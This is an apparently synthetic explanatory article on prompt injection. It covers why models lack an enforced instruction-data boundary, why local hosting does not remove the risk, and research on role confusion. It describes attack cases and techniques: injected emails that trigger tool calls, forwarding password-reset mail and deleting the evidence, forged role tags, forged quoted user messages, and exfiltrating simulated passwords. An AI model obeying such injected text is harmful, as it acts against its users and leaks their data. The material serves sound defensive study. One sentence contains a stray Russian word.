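# Prompt injection: why language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and why the hosting location does not change this

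## What is prompt injection, and what does hosting have to do with it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts a request in text that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model carries it out as if its user or developer had made it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow the instruction.

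Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows text from a less trusted source as if it were an instruction from a more trusted one. The people who build and use the software decide which sources take priority. In the recruiter's case, the scoring criteria take priority over anything a candidate writes, and the attack succeeds when the candidate's text overrides those criteria in the model's output.

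The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection at the top of its list for applications built on language models. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in October 2025, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in *Prompt injection* (2025). Some vulnerable applications send their text to a model in a provider's data centre. Others run a model on the user's own machine, which users may understandably hope is harder to attack.

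### An email assistant, step by step

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The function's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. Its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again, so a 200-token summary takes 200 runs. The single sequence that the model reads before producing each token is called the context window. The probabilities depend only on this sequence and the weights.

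The developer of an email assistant writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the software puts at the start of the context window. In it, the developer tells the model to help with email, read and send messages when the user asks, and keep summaries short. The user then asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The model can only produce tokens, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Instead, the developer has described some tools to it and a format for requesting them. When the model writes text in that format, naming a tool and filling in details such as a recipient, it has made a tool call. Ordinary software recognises the format, fetches the mail or sends the message, and adds the result to the context window. An agent is a system in which the model repeats this loop by itself, choosing each step based on the last result.

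When the model starts its summary, the context window holds text from the developer, the user, and anyone who sent an email that morning. The software joins these pieces using a chat template, which fixes their order and inserts role tags that label each piece as system, user, assistant or tool text. The emails therefore have a label, but the label is made of tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and a model can still act on a request in the labeled text.

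*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi et al., 2024) describes a simulated email client in which one of the emails contained such a request. The client used Phi-3-medium, an open-weight model from Microsoft, which means that anyone with the hardware can download its weights and run it. The model's instructions allowed it to send mail at the user's request but forbade it to answer requests it found in the emails. The user asked for a summary. One email came from a colleague, Daniel, who was planning a team event and asked the user to reply with a confirmation. The model wrote a tool call that sent Daniel the confirmation.

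Daniel was asking a person for a reply, but the model treated his sentence as an instruction to itself. Zverev and colleagues call the missing property instruction-data separation, the degree to which a model executes text when it is placed as an instruction but only processes the same text when it is placed as data. One transcript from a 2024 model doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the fault can occur without an attacker. Willison describes a sillier case, in which a chatbot that answered questions from his software's manual began to speak as a gerbil because the release notes included a sample command asking a model to play one.

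An attacker can exploit the same fault deliberately. In an example Willison has used since 2023, a stranger emails someone whose assistant can search, send and delete mail, and asks the assistant to find the person's password-reset emails, forward them to the stranger, and delete the evidence. The mechanism is the same as in Daniel's confirmation, with a few more tool calls. The damage depends on what the developer has connected to the model. A translation program with no tools and no private data can at worst produce a bad translation. For a system with tools, David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

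### From direct to indirect injection

The first attacks described were direct, meaning that the attacker was the user, typing into the application's own input box. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, when GPT-3 was used through a paid online service. Ten days later, the Twitter user himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and called the idea prompt injection.

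On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a program asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence, but the sentence contained an instruction to output something else, and GPT-3 followed it. It did so even when a longer prompt warned it about this trick. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection"; Willison (2025) later credited himbodhisattva with coining it four months earlier. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, reports that Jon Cefalu had disclosed the vulnerability confidentially in May, before Goodside published it in September. Within days of Willison's 2022 post, users got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot to print its hidden instructions and threaten the president.

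In all of these cases, the person who wrote the hostile text was also the person using the program. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks by someone other than the user. Companies had begun to connect models to search engines, mailboxes and code editors, so models now read text by people who had no access to the application. An attacker could put instructions in content that the model was likely to read during its task, which is called indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, against code-completion engines, and against test applications of their own.

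They also classified the ways an injection can reach a model. An attacker can publish the text on a web page or in a code repository, where a system may retrieve it. The Bing sidebar in Microsoft's browser picked up instructions on the open page even when they were invisible to human visitors. An attacker can also send the text directly, as in the email example, which requires only the recipient's address. Sometimes users paste it into a chat themselves after copying a passage from a hostile site. Finally, a short injection can simply make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves little for a filter to catch in the first document.

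Indirect prompt injection is the kind relevant to hosting. Someone who runs a model alone on a laptop has little reason to inject instructions into it, but strangers can still put instructions in the messages they send her.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Both kinds of injection differ from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the model's own rules, for instance to obtain weapon-making instructions it was trained not to give. In an indirect injection, a third party acts against the user, who may never find out. Willison's test for prompt injection is whether the software has joined trusted and untrusted text into one prompt.

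Usage varies, though. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which has some merit because the two overlap. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who overrides those rules has arguably carried out both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking need separate names because a remedy for one can miss the other. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but forwarding an email is not a harmful request, and the assistant has to do it whenever its user asks. Zverev and colleagues argue that what matters about an injected instruction is its source, which training a model only to reject harmful content does not address. Willison points out that this affects commercial products, since a detector trained on known jailbreaks might block a request for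 a napalm recipe but pass an email that asks the assistant to send last quarter's sales figures to a stranger.

### Where a model can run

A language model runs on a computer that stores its weights and does the arithmetic. The common hosting arrangements differ in who owns that computer and who else could see the text it processes.

| Arrangement | Who runs the hardware | Who else could read the text | Weights |
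|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API (an interface through which other programs send requests over the internet) | The model's developer or a partner | The provider | Usually secret |
| Open-weight model on a rented endpoint | A hosting company | The hosting company | Public |
| Private cloud | A cloud company, in an environment reserved for one customer | The cloud company, within limits set by contract and encryption | Public, or licensed |
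| Laptop or office server | The user or the user's organisation | Nobody, provided the software sends nothing out | Usually public |

Self-hosting, the last row, means running a model on hardware that the user or their organisation controls, though people often use the term loosely to include a private cloud.

There are good reasons to expect self-hosting to be safer. In most of computing, a machine that accepts no connections from strangers is harder to attack than one that serves the whole internet. A law firm that summarises its files on its own server does not have to trust a provider's promises about logging or about training on customer data, and a break-in at the provider cannot expose files it never had. These are real benefits, and they amount to keeping what the user gives the model confidential from the provider.

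Resistance to injection is a different property, which concerns what the text a model reads can make it do. The protections in the previous paragraph do not affect it, because they keep outsiders away from the machine, while an injection comes in with material that the user asked the model to read. If the email assistant runs on a laptop, it still downloads the stranger's message and reads it into the context window. Greshake and colleagues noted early on that even an offline model that looks things up in personal files is open to an attacker who can get text into those files.

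A system can resist prompt injection without keeping data confidential from the provider, and the reverse is also true. A model on a provider's servers might resist nearly every injection while the provider's staff read the logs. A model on a laptop might send nothing to the provider and still follow any instruction in an incoming message. However, a successful injection can itself leak private data, so a user who moved to a laptop to keep her mail from a company may expose it to whoever wrote the injection.

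### Three claims to examine

The first claim is that the missing boundary is structural. David C writes that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". If he is right, the weakness comes from how these models process text, and a vendor cannot patch it like an ordinary bug. The claim would be much weaker if training or a different model design could separate instructions from data well enough to rely on.

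Researchers measure the effect of prompt injection by staging attacks against a model and reporting the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the model achieves the attacker's goal. Published rates run from under 1% to nearly 100%. Either models differ enormously or researchers are counting different things, and comparing two rates without knowing which is true may mislead readers about both.

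*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, which the browser company Brave published in June 2026, makes the strongest form of the claim about hosting, that the weakness "is not dependent on where the model runs". Brave builds AI features into its own browser and has a commercial interest in how people see the risks of rival products. Its evidence is one successful attack on a cloud product and one on a local product. This shows that running a model locally does not make it immune, but it cannot show that attacks succeed equally often in both settings, because the two products did different jobs on different systems and Brave did not set out to compare rates.

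A different kind of argument supports the stronger claim that the same model has the same injection rate on any host. The probabilities a model computes depend on its weights and the tokens in its context window, neither of which contains the machine's address. But people who move from a provider's API to a laptop seldom keep the same model. They tend to switch to a smaller one, which Brave expects to be worse at telling malicious instructions from trusted ones. They also lose any filters the provider ran around its model, and an attacker can usually download the new model's weights and practise on them. Any of these changes could raise the injection rate on the laptop, even if the location has no effect.

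## Why does a language model have no enforced boundary between instructions and data?

The email assistant's software has a full record of where its text came from. It read the system prompt from the developer's files and fetched Daniel's message from a mailbox. The model receives this text as one long sequence in which only a few role tags indicate the source, and the model's weights determine whether those tags affect its output.

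### From an email to a tool call

The chat template joins the messages and their role tags into one string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the model's output as $F(p \,\|\, d)$, where $F$ is the model, $p$ is the developer's prompt, $d$ is the data, and the double bar joins them into one string.

A program called a tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The token "send" gets the same integer whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Developers and users both write in ordinary language, so their text shares many tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens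 in the system prompts also appeared in the messages.

Next, the model looks up each integer in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers that later steps can do arithmetic on. Identical integers give identical vectors. The model also uses each token's position in the sequence, which is a clue to the token's source because the system prompt usually comes first, but the model has to learn what to infer from that position.

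The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position with information from other positions. The model multiplies each vector by learned matrices to get three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it can read, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives the standard formula:

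$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Pant and colleagues split the resulting sum by source. In simplified notation, the last position in the sequence, $c$, receives

$$\sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} v_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} v_j$$

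where $T$ is the set of positions with trusted text, $U$ is the set with untrusted text, $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight on position $j$, and $v_j$ is its value. The two halves have the same form. If the weights on the emails come to 0.4 and the weights on everything else come to 0.6, the model adds both contributions together and passes on the total, with no separate record of which part came from whom.

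Standard models have one hard rule about influence, the causal mask, which prevents each position from reading later positions. A stranger's email therefore cannot alter the vectors for a system prompt that comes before it. The mask does not protect the output, because the model produces each new token from the end of the sequence, where it can read both the system prompt and the email.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Some of these tokens would continue the summary, and others would begin a tool call, as happened with Daniel's email. Software that receives a tool call can check the tool's name and the recipient's address, but the call does not show which tokens in the context window made it probable.

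A role tag enters this process as one or more tokens, each with its own vector. Attention can carry information from the tag to the text it labels, and training can reduce the weight the model gives to requests in that text. So *Cybersecurity AI* overstates the problem when it claims that untrusted tokens can influence the output just as strongly as trusted ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) more carefully claims that attention mechanisms do not distinguish between instructions and untrusted data. The distinction is not built into the attention operation, though training may encode one in the model's weights.

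An attacker can also write text that imitates a role tag. Pant and colleagues note that if the software converts this text into the same token as a genuine tag, the model receives the same vector for both. Software can prevent this forgery by encoding any role tag in an email as ordinary characters. Even then, the genuine tag is only one input to a learned function. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) finds that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its tag.

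### How databases and processors enforce a boundary

A badly written website that looks up customers by surname might paste whatever the visitor types into a database command and send the whole string to the database. There, a parser works out the structure of the command from the grammar of the SQL language. In an SQL injection, the visitor types punctuation that ends the surname early, followed by a command, and the parser treats the visitor's text as part of the program.

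A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The developer's code sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database determines what the command does from the developer's text alone, then compares the visitor's text with the stored surnames. If the visitor enters a hostile command, the database treats it as a surname and finds no matching customer.

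Processors had a similar problem, because programs keep their instructions and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends more data than the program has room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which can make the processor run the attacker's data as instructions. Operating systems can now mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, and the processor will not run anything in a non-executable region. This protection was meant to stop processors from running freshly delivered data, and it did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, points out that it did not end such attacks, because attackers learned to string together pieces of code that were already in executable memory.

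The database treats every surname as a surname, and the processor checks only the mark on the memory, so neither has to determine whether the data is hostile. A role tag resembles that mark, but a language model has no equivalent of the processor's block on running code from marked memory.

The database remedy is hard to copy because it relies on a parser. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has no such grammar. If Daniel writes "Please reply to confirm" in an email, the sentence is an instruction to the recipient, but for an assistant summarising the email it is information about what Daniel wants. English grammar has no rule that determines which reading applies.

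### The telephone network and the confused deputy

Security technologist Bruce Schneier made a similar comparison between language models and AT&T's old phone network in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay on his blog. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the same channel carried callers' voices and the commands to the switches. John Draper did it with a plastic whistle from a cereal box. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but this type of attack remained possible until a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s.

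Schneier argues that language models mix data and control in the same way, so developers can block individual injections but not the whole class. He thinks the telephone network's solution is unavailable for now because people want the text they give a model to change what it does. He describes this as the model modifying itself, which is a little misleading because the text changes the output, not the weights. He predicts that a researcher will one day work out how to separate data from control.

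David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection because engineers who know how thoroughly parameterised queries fixed SQL injection may expect a similar fix. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead.

A confused deputy is a program that someone gets to use privileges they lack on their behalf. Suppose a backup program can read every file on an office computer and will copy any file an employee requests to that employee's folder. An employee who is not allowed to open the payroll file can ask the program for a copy. The developer can fix this by making the program check the employee's permissions first, which works because the request arrives under the employee's account.

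An email assistant is a deputy too, since it has the user's permission to send mail. But a request in a stranger's email reaches the model in the same sequence as the user's request, and the resulting tool call has no account attached to it, so the software cannot check the requester's permissions. David C therefore argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce how often a language model gets confused and how much damage follows. He считает it "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

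### Why the model can't simply ignore the data

The crudest remedy would be to set every attention weight on an untrusted position to zero. The assistant would then be immune to injection, but it couldn't summarise an email, because the summary has to depend on the email's content. Users want a boundary that lets an email determine the summary's content but not the assistant's actions.

Even that would be too strict for many tasks. A user might ask the assistant to do whatever Daniel needs for the team event, or ask a coding agent to install a program by following its manual. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct action depends on what the agent reads while doing it. It writes the action as $a_t = \pi(q, C_t)$, where $q$ is the user's request, $C_t$ is everything the agent has read by step $t$, and $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing. The task requires the action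 to depend on $C_t$, so an attacker who can alter part of $C_t$ may be able to alter the action. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that most approaches to defence overlook such tasks.

Web browsers face a version of this problem, because a page often needs to run a script from another site. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the browser usually knows the address a script came from and can confine the script to a sandbox with limited permissions. According to the paper, agents currently lack both safeguards, because the source of an instruction is hard to establish and the methods for limiting its authority are at best probabilistic.

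Some attacks contain no instructions, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a factual claim. If it is true, the agent should probably act on it, and a defence that stops the agent from relying on the email at all would ignore a real approval. If it is false, the attacker wants the agent to act on it. Similarly, an invoice with a false bank account number could lead an agent to pay a thief even if it follows only its user's instructions.

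### Three meanings of "architectural"

People who call prompt injection an architectural problem may mean that current designs enforce no boundary between instructions and data, that training can never bring the failure rate to zero, or that no possible language model could have such a boundary. These claims need different evidence, and the first, which is the weakest, does not imply the others.

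The claim about current designs follows from the steps above, because every token in a standard model's context window can affect the output, and no step prevents this based on the token's source. Practitioners still usually explain the problem this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, who blamed the single token sequence and the lack of any reliable way to enforce different privileges within it.

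### Can training bring the failure rate to zero?

Developers can train a model to prioritise text with trusted role tags. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this reduces the risk of injection but does not eliminate it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It bases this on experience, including years in which attackers repeatedly defeated similar defences for image-recognition models. That experience is a good reason for pessimism, but it doesn't prove that future defences will fail.

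In a preprint, Pant and two other independent researchers offer a proof about a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its decisions about tools, refusals and memory depend only on what an untrusted text means, not on its wording or encoding. Formally, if $u$ and $u'$ are two untrusted texts with the same meaning and $s$ is the trusted prompt, the model must give the same probabilities to these decisions after $s \,\|\, u$ as after $s \,\|\, u'$.

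The proof has three parts. First, untrusted text affects the position where the model makes its decisions, which is the sum of trusted and untrusted contributions described earlier. Second, the model cannot perfectly recover the source of a text from its internal vectors. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any method could achieve is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

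where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error rate of at least 5%. Third, a text can be reworded in an unlimited number of ways, while training covers a finite number, so correct behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

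The overlap is certain for the first vectors, since the same token always produces the same one. Pant and colleagues have to assume it in deeper layers, where attention has mixed in information about role tags and position. They support the assumption with measurements on the model Llama 3.1 8B, in which trusted and untrusted text grew further apart by layer 8 and then somewhat closer again towards the output. But they used a different measure of distance, which can be small even for distributions that never overlap, so the measurements do not show whether the assumption is correct.

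The argument depends mostly on the third part, which would apply to almost anything a machine learns from examples. It shows only that training alone cannot guarantee semantic-faithful control, although the last step of the proof is worded as if every trained model lacks it. This property also differs from resistance to injection. A model that obeyed every request in every email, however it was worded, would have semantic-faithful control.

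When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused all five. The injected text changed the length and phrasing of the replies, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not violate their property. A 2023 result supports their argument better. Researchers found meaningless strings that, when added to harmful requests, made models comply instead of refusing. Real models can therefore fail in the way the theorem describes, even if the theorem does not prove that they must.

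Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent cannot reliably both block attacks and carry out genuine requests when the two look identical to it. Suppose the department head has approved a refund in one situation, and an attacker has made up the approval in another. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both, it must pay with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the genuine refund with probability $1 - p$. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

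The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works, so it holds for any agent, including a human secretary with the same inbox, and is not evidence of a flaw specific to language models. It also requires two situations that the agent cannot tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. A trusted check, such as asking the department head, can remove the ambiguity.

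Their experiments suggest that the ambiguity is common in email, though. They generated 4,200 pairs of messages that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other only mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Given only the email, two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, could barely tell them apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

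Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had a model rewrite emails repeatedly until an assistant sent a message its user had not authorised. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, each of which allowed up to three series of 15 attempts. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The assistant had no way to check whether the user had written it, but a mail server's records might have shown that the quoted message never existed.

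A third result concerns filters that rewrite text before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter cannot simultaneously leave every safe input unchanged, give similar outputs for similar inputs, and make every output safe. Suppose inputs lie along a line from safe to unsafe. The filter must leave every input on the safe side unchanged, right up to the edge. Because its output cannot jump there, it must also leave the input at the edge unchanged, and that input is not strictly safe.

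The theorem requires the inputs to form a connected space, with no gaps between safe and unsafe ones. Text comes in separate tokens, so Bhatt and colleagues extend the argument to continuous functions that fit the separate points, and prove a different trade-off for finite sets of inputs. A computer has checked the proofs, which rules out most errors in the reasoning but does not show that real filters meet the theorem's conditions. Many filters don't meet them. For example, a filter that blocks a suspicious email outright, instead of rewriting it, makes a jump that the theorem excludes. Bhatt and colleagues also state that their result does not rule out success through training or a different architecture.

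### Could any language model have a boundary?

The claim that no language model could ever have a boundary has the least support. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a later essay on Schneier's blog, calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but it attributes part of the weakness to training choices that developers could change. Pant and colleagues exempt several designs from their theorem, including models that process trusted and untrusted text separately and models that block certain attention paths between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists similar ideas for future research, such as blocks of data that the model cannot execute.

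The causal mask is a hard rule built into attention, based on token order. Designers could add a rule based on source, but it is difficult to decide what it should forbid. The model generates the summary and the tool call through the same process, one token at a time, so a rule that kept the email away from the tool call would have to leave it available for the summary. *ASIDE* (2025) takes a more modest approach, giving instruction tokens and data tokens different vectors. An email's author cannot forge that difference, but the model still has to learn how to respond to it.

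The system around a model can enforce a boundary that the model itself lacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for a system that permanently withdraws the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the model reads any untrusted text. Within stated limits, the guarantee holds however the model behaves. For instance, it covers injections aimed at a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance, but not a planner that is itself untrusted. The rule also restricts legitimate use, since an email assistant could not reply to Daniel after reading his message, even if its user wanted it to.

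### The case for blaming training

An opposing view holds that the main fault lies in how developers train models. The role tags are present in the model's input, and nothing in attention prevents a model from using them correctly. With the right weights, a standard model could in principle report the requests in an email and act on them only if its user had asked it to.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* notes that training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The later essay on Schneier's blog adds that developers design models to please users and train them for average cases, while security depends on unusual cases. Ye and colleagues distinguish between models that ignore commands in tool output because they recognise it as tool output and models that have only memorised familiar attacks. They think current defences rely mostly on memorisation, which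 would leave room for better training, although they also describe the underlying fault as structural.

Both views can be partly right, because the architecture makes the failure possible and training affects how often it happens. The disagreement is over whether developers could find weights that never fail, and whether they could know they had. Today they mostly learn how a model responds to injections by testing it on some of them. A developer who uses a parameterised query doesn't have to test every surname, because the database handles them all the same way.

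## What do models use to tell who is speaking?

The conversations in a model's training data contain many clues to who wrote each passage. Users tend to ask questions and make requests, while tool results tend to be web pages, search listings or program output. These clues normally match the role tags, so a model can do well in training by relying on the tags, the style or both. In a prompt injection, a request phrased like a user's arrives inside a tool tag, so the style and the tag conflict. Ye and colleagues developed a way to measure which of the two has more effect on a model's internal vectors.

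### Measuring role inside a model

After each layer, a model has one vector for every token in the context window. A linear probe is a small, separate classifier that takes one of these vectors and estimates some property of the token, in this case its role. The probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each role, then converts the sums into probabilities:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

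Here $h$ is the token's vector, $w_r$ and $b_r$ are constants the probe learned for role $r$, and the denominator sums over all roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness", and they name the other probabilities the same way. A token with high Userness has a vector similar to those of tokens in user tags.

Ye and colleagues trained their probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long. They made five copies of every passage and put one each in system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning tags (reasoning is the working that some models write before they answer). Because the copies contained the same words, differences between their vectors had to come from the tags. A probe trained on real conversations, with the role tags as the correct answers, could have scored well just by detecting questions and requests,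 without responding to the tags. The researchers also controlled for the position of the text in the sequence, and they trained the probe only on the vectors of the words, not on those of the tags.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The assistant's replies had an average Assistantness of 96% with the correct tags and 92% without any tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the replies again scored 92%, and their Userness was only 1%. The probe had learned to detect only the effect of tags, so the style of the replies must affect the model's vectors in much the same way as an assistant tag does.

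### User text inside tool tags

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 conversations based on messages from real users. They measured the users' text first in its correct tags, then in tool tags, where an injected request would be. If the tags determined the model's representation of role, Userness would fall to about 0% and Toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
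|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness stayed below 20%. These figures come from the middle layers, but the pattern was similar throughout each model. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases like this, where the model represents text from one role as if it came from another.

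They conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal vectors. This claim is stronger than their measurements support. The probes could tell the tags apart in neutral web text, so the tags do affect the vectors, and in the test above the tool tags raised Toolness from at most 5.3% to between 9% and 20%. The probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so a strong signal from style leaves little probability for the role the tag indicates. A vector might still hold the true role in some form that this probe does not measure. The results do show that style and tags affect the vectors in overlapping ways, and that style usually has the larger effect.

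Like style, position can mislead models. The model gpt-oss-20b had apparently learned that system text comes first. Text at the start of the sequence had a Systemness close to 100% even without a tag. When the researchers moved the real system prompt to the 100th token, its Systemness was about 5%, despite its correct tag.

All four models have between 20 and 120 billion weights, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Outsiders can't easily probe the leading commercial models, because a probe needs the internal vectors, which providers generally keep private.

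### Does role confusion predict successful attacks?

A misleading vector matters for security only if it affects what the model does. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b access to a command line and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a command to upload a file of simulated passwords from the agent's folder to an outside server.

The researchers wrote 212 templates to put around the same command. In some they claimed, in plain words, that the command came from the user or from a tool. In others they imitated the role tags of other companies' models, and in 30 they gave no information about the command's role. They ran 1,000 attempts, each with a randomly chosen template in one of ten Wikipedia articles, and measured the Userness of the command alone. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and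 70% in the group with the highest, and the success rate rose almost steadily in between.

Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Those templates may have been better attacks for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model, to separate the effect of Userness from that of the claimed role. Userness still predicted success among templates that claimed the same role, where an increase of ten percentage points was associated with odds of success about 1.8 times as high.

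This experiment used only gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack. In a related test, it followed 26% of standard injections, while the other models followed at most 2%. The rise from 2% to 70% may not occur in models that resist nearly all such attacks.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tried an adapted version of the role probe on two other open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless texts and measured how well Systemness distinguished the two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen, the probe scored 0.82 for injections that succeeded and 0.63 for those that failed. On Gemma, the scores were 0.80 and 0.76.

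Role confusion was therefore associated with successful injections in these models too, though only slightly in Gemma. Gupta and Tembey also measured how far each model's attention had shifted away from the user's task. This shift was a better signal, separating successful injections from harmless text with scores of 0.95 and 0.89. Role may be one of several influences on that shift.

### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

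Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion causes injections to succeed, but a correlation alone cannot establish this. The templates might alter some third factor that changes both the command's Userness and the model's behaviour.

Charles Ye, commenting online as charlescye, defends the causal claim by ruling out other explanations. The researchers measured Userness before the model produced any output, so the attack's success could not have caused it. A third factor that explained both would have to vary with the real role tags, respond to false claims about role, and influence whether the model obeys. Ye thinks any such factor would be the role itself or a component of it.

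This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the templates affect success only by changing the role the model assigns to the command. A template that imitates a role tag might also set the command apart from the surrounding article, which could make the model more likely to act on it regardless of the role.

A more direct test is to alter the vectors while leaving the text unchanged. Two follow-up studies tried this on gpt-oss-20b and got different results. *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, a post by Mogford on the forum LessWrong, tested another attack from the original paper. This attack imitates a model's own reasoning, and it originally succeeded about 60% of the time against models that resisted nearly all standard attacks. Mogford ran a small replication with 16 harmful requests on a single consumer graphics card, and the main results were broadly consistent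 with the original paper's. But shifting the model's vectors along the direction that the probe measures barely changed the attack's success rate.

Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever, although cooling the thermometer doesn't treat the patient. To check his method, he then shifted the vectors in a direction designed to change whether the model complied. That barely worked either, so his method could not have detected a causal effect even if one existed. Next he replaced the vectors for the attacker's text with those from a reworded version that the model usually refused. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford concludes that neither test settles the question. Ye replied, agreeing that the probe's direction only measures the role signal and does not control it.

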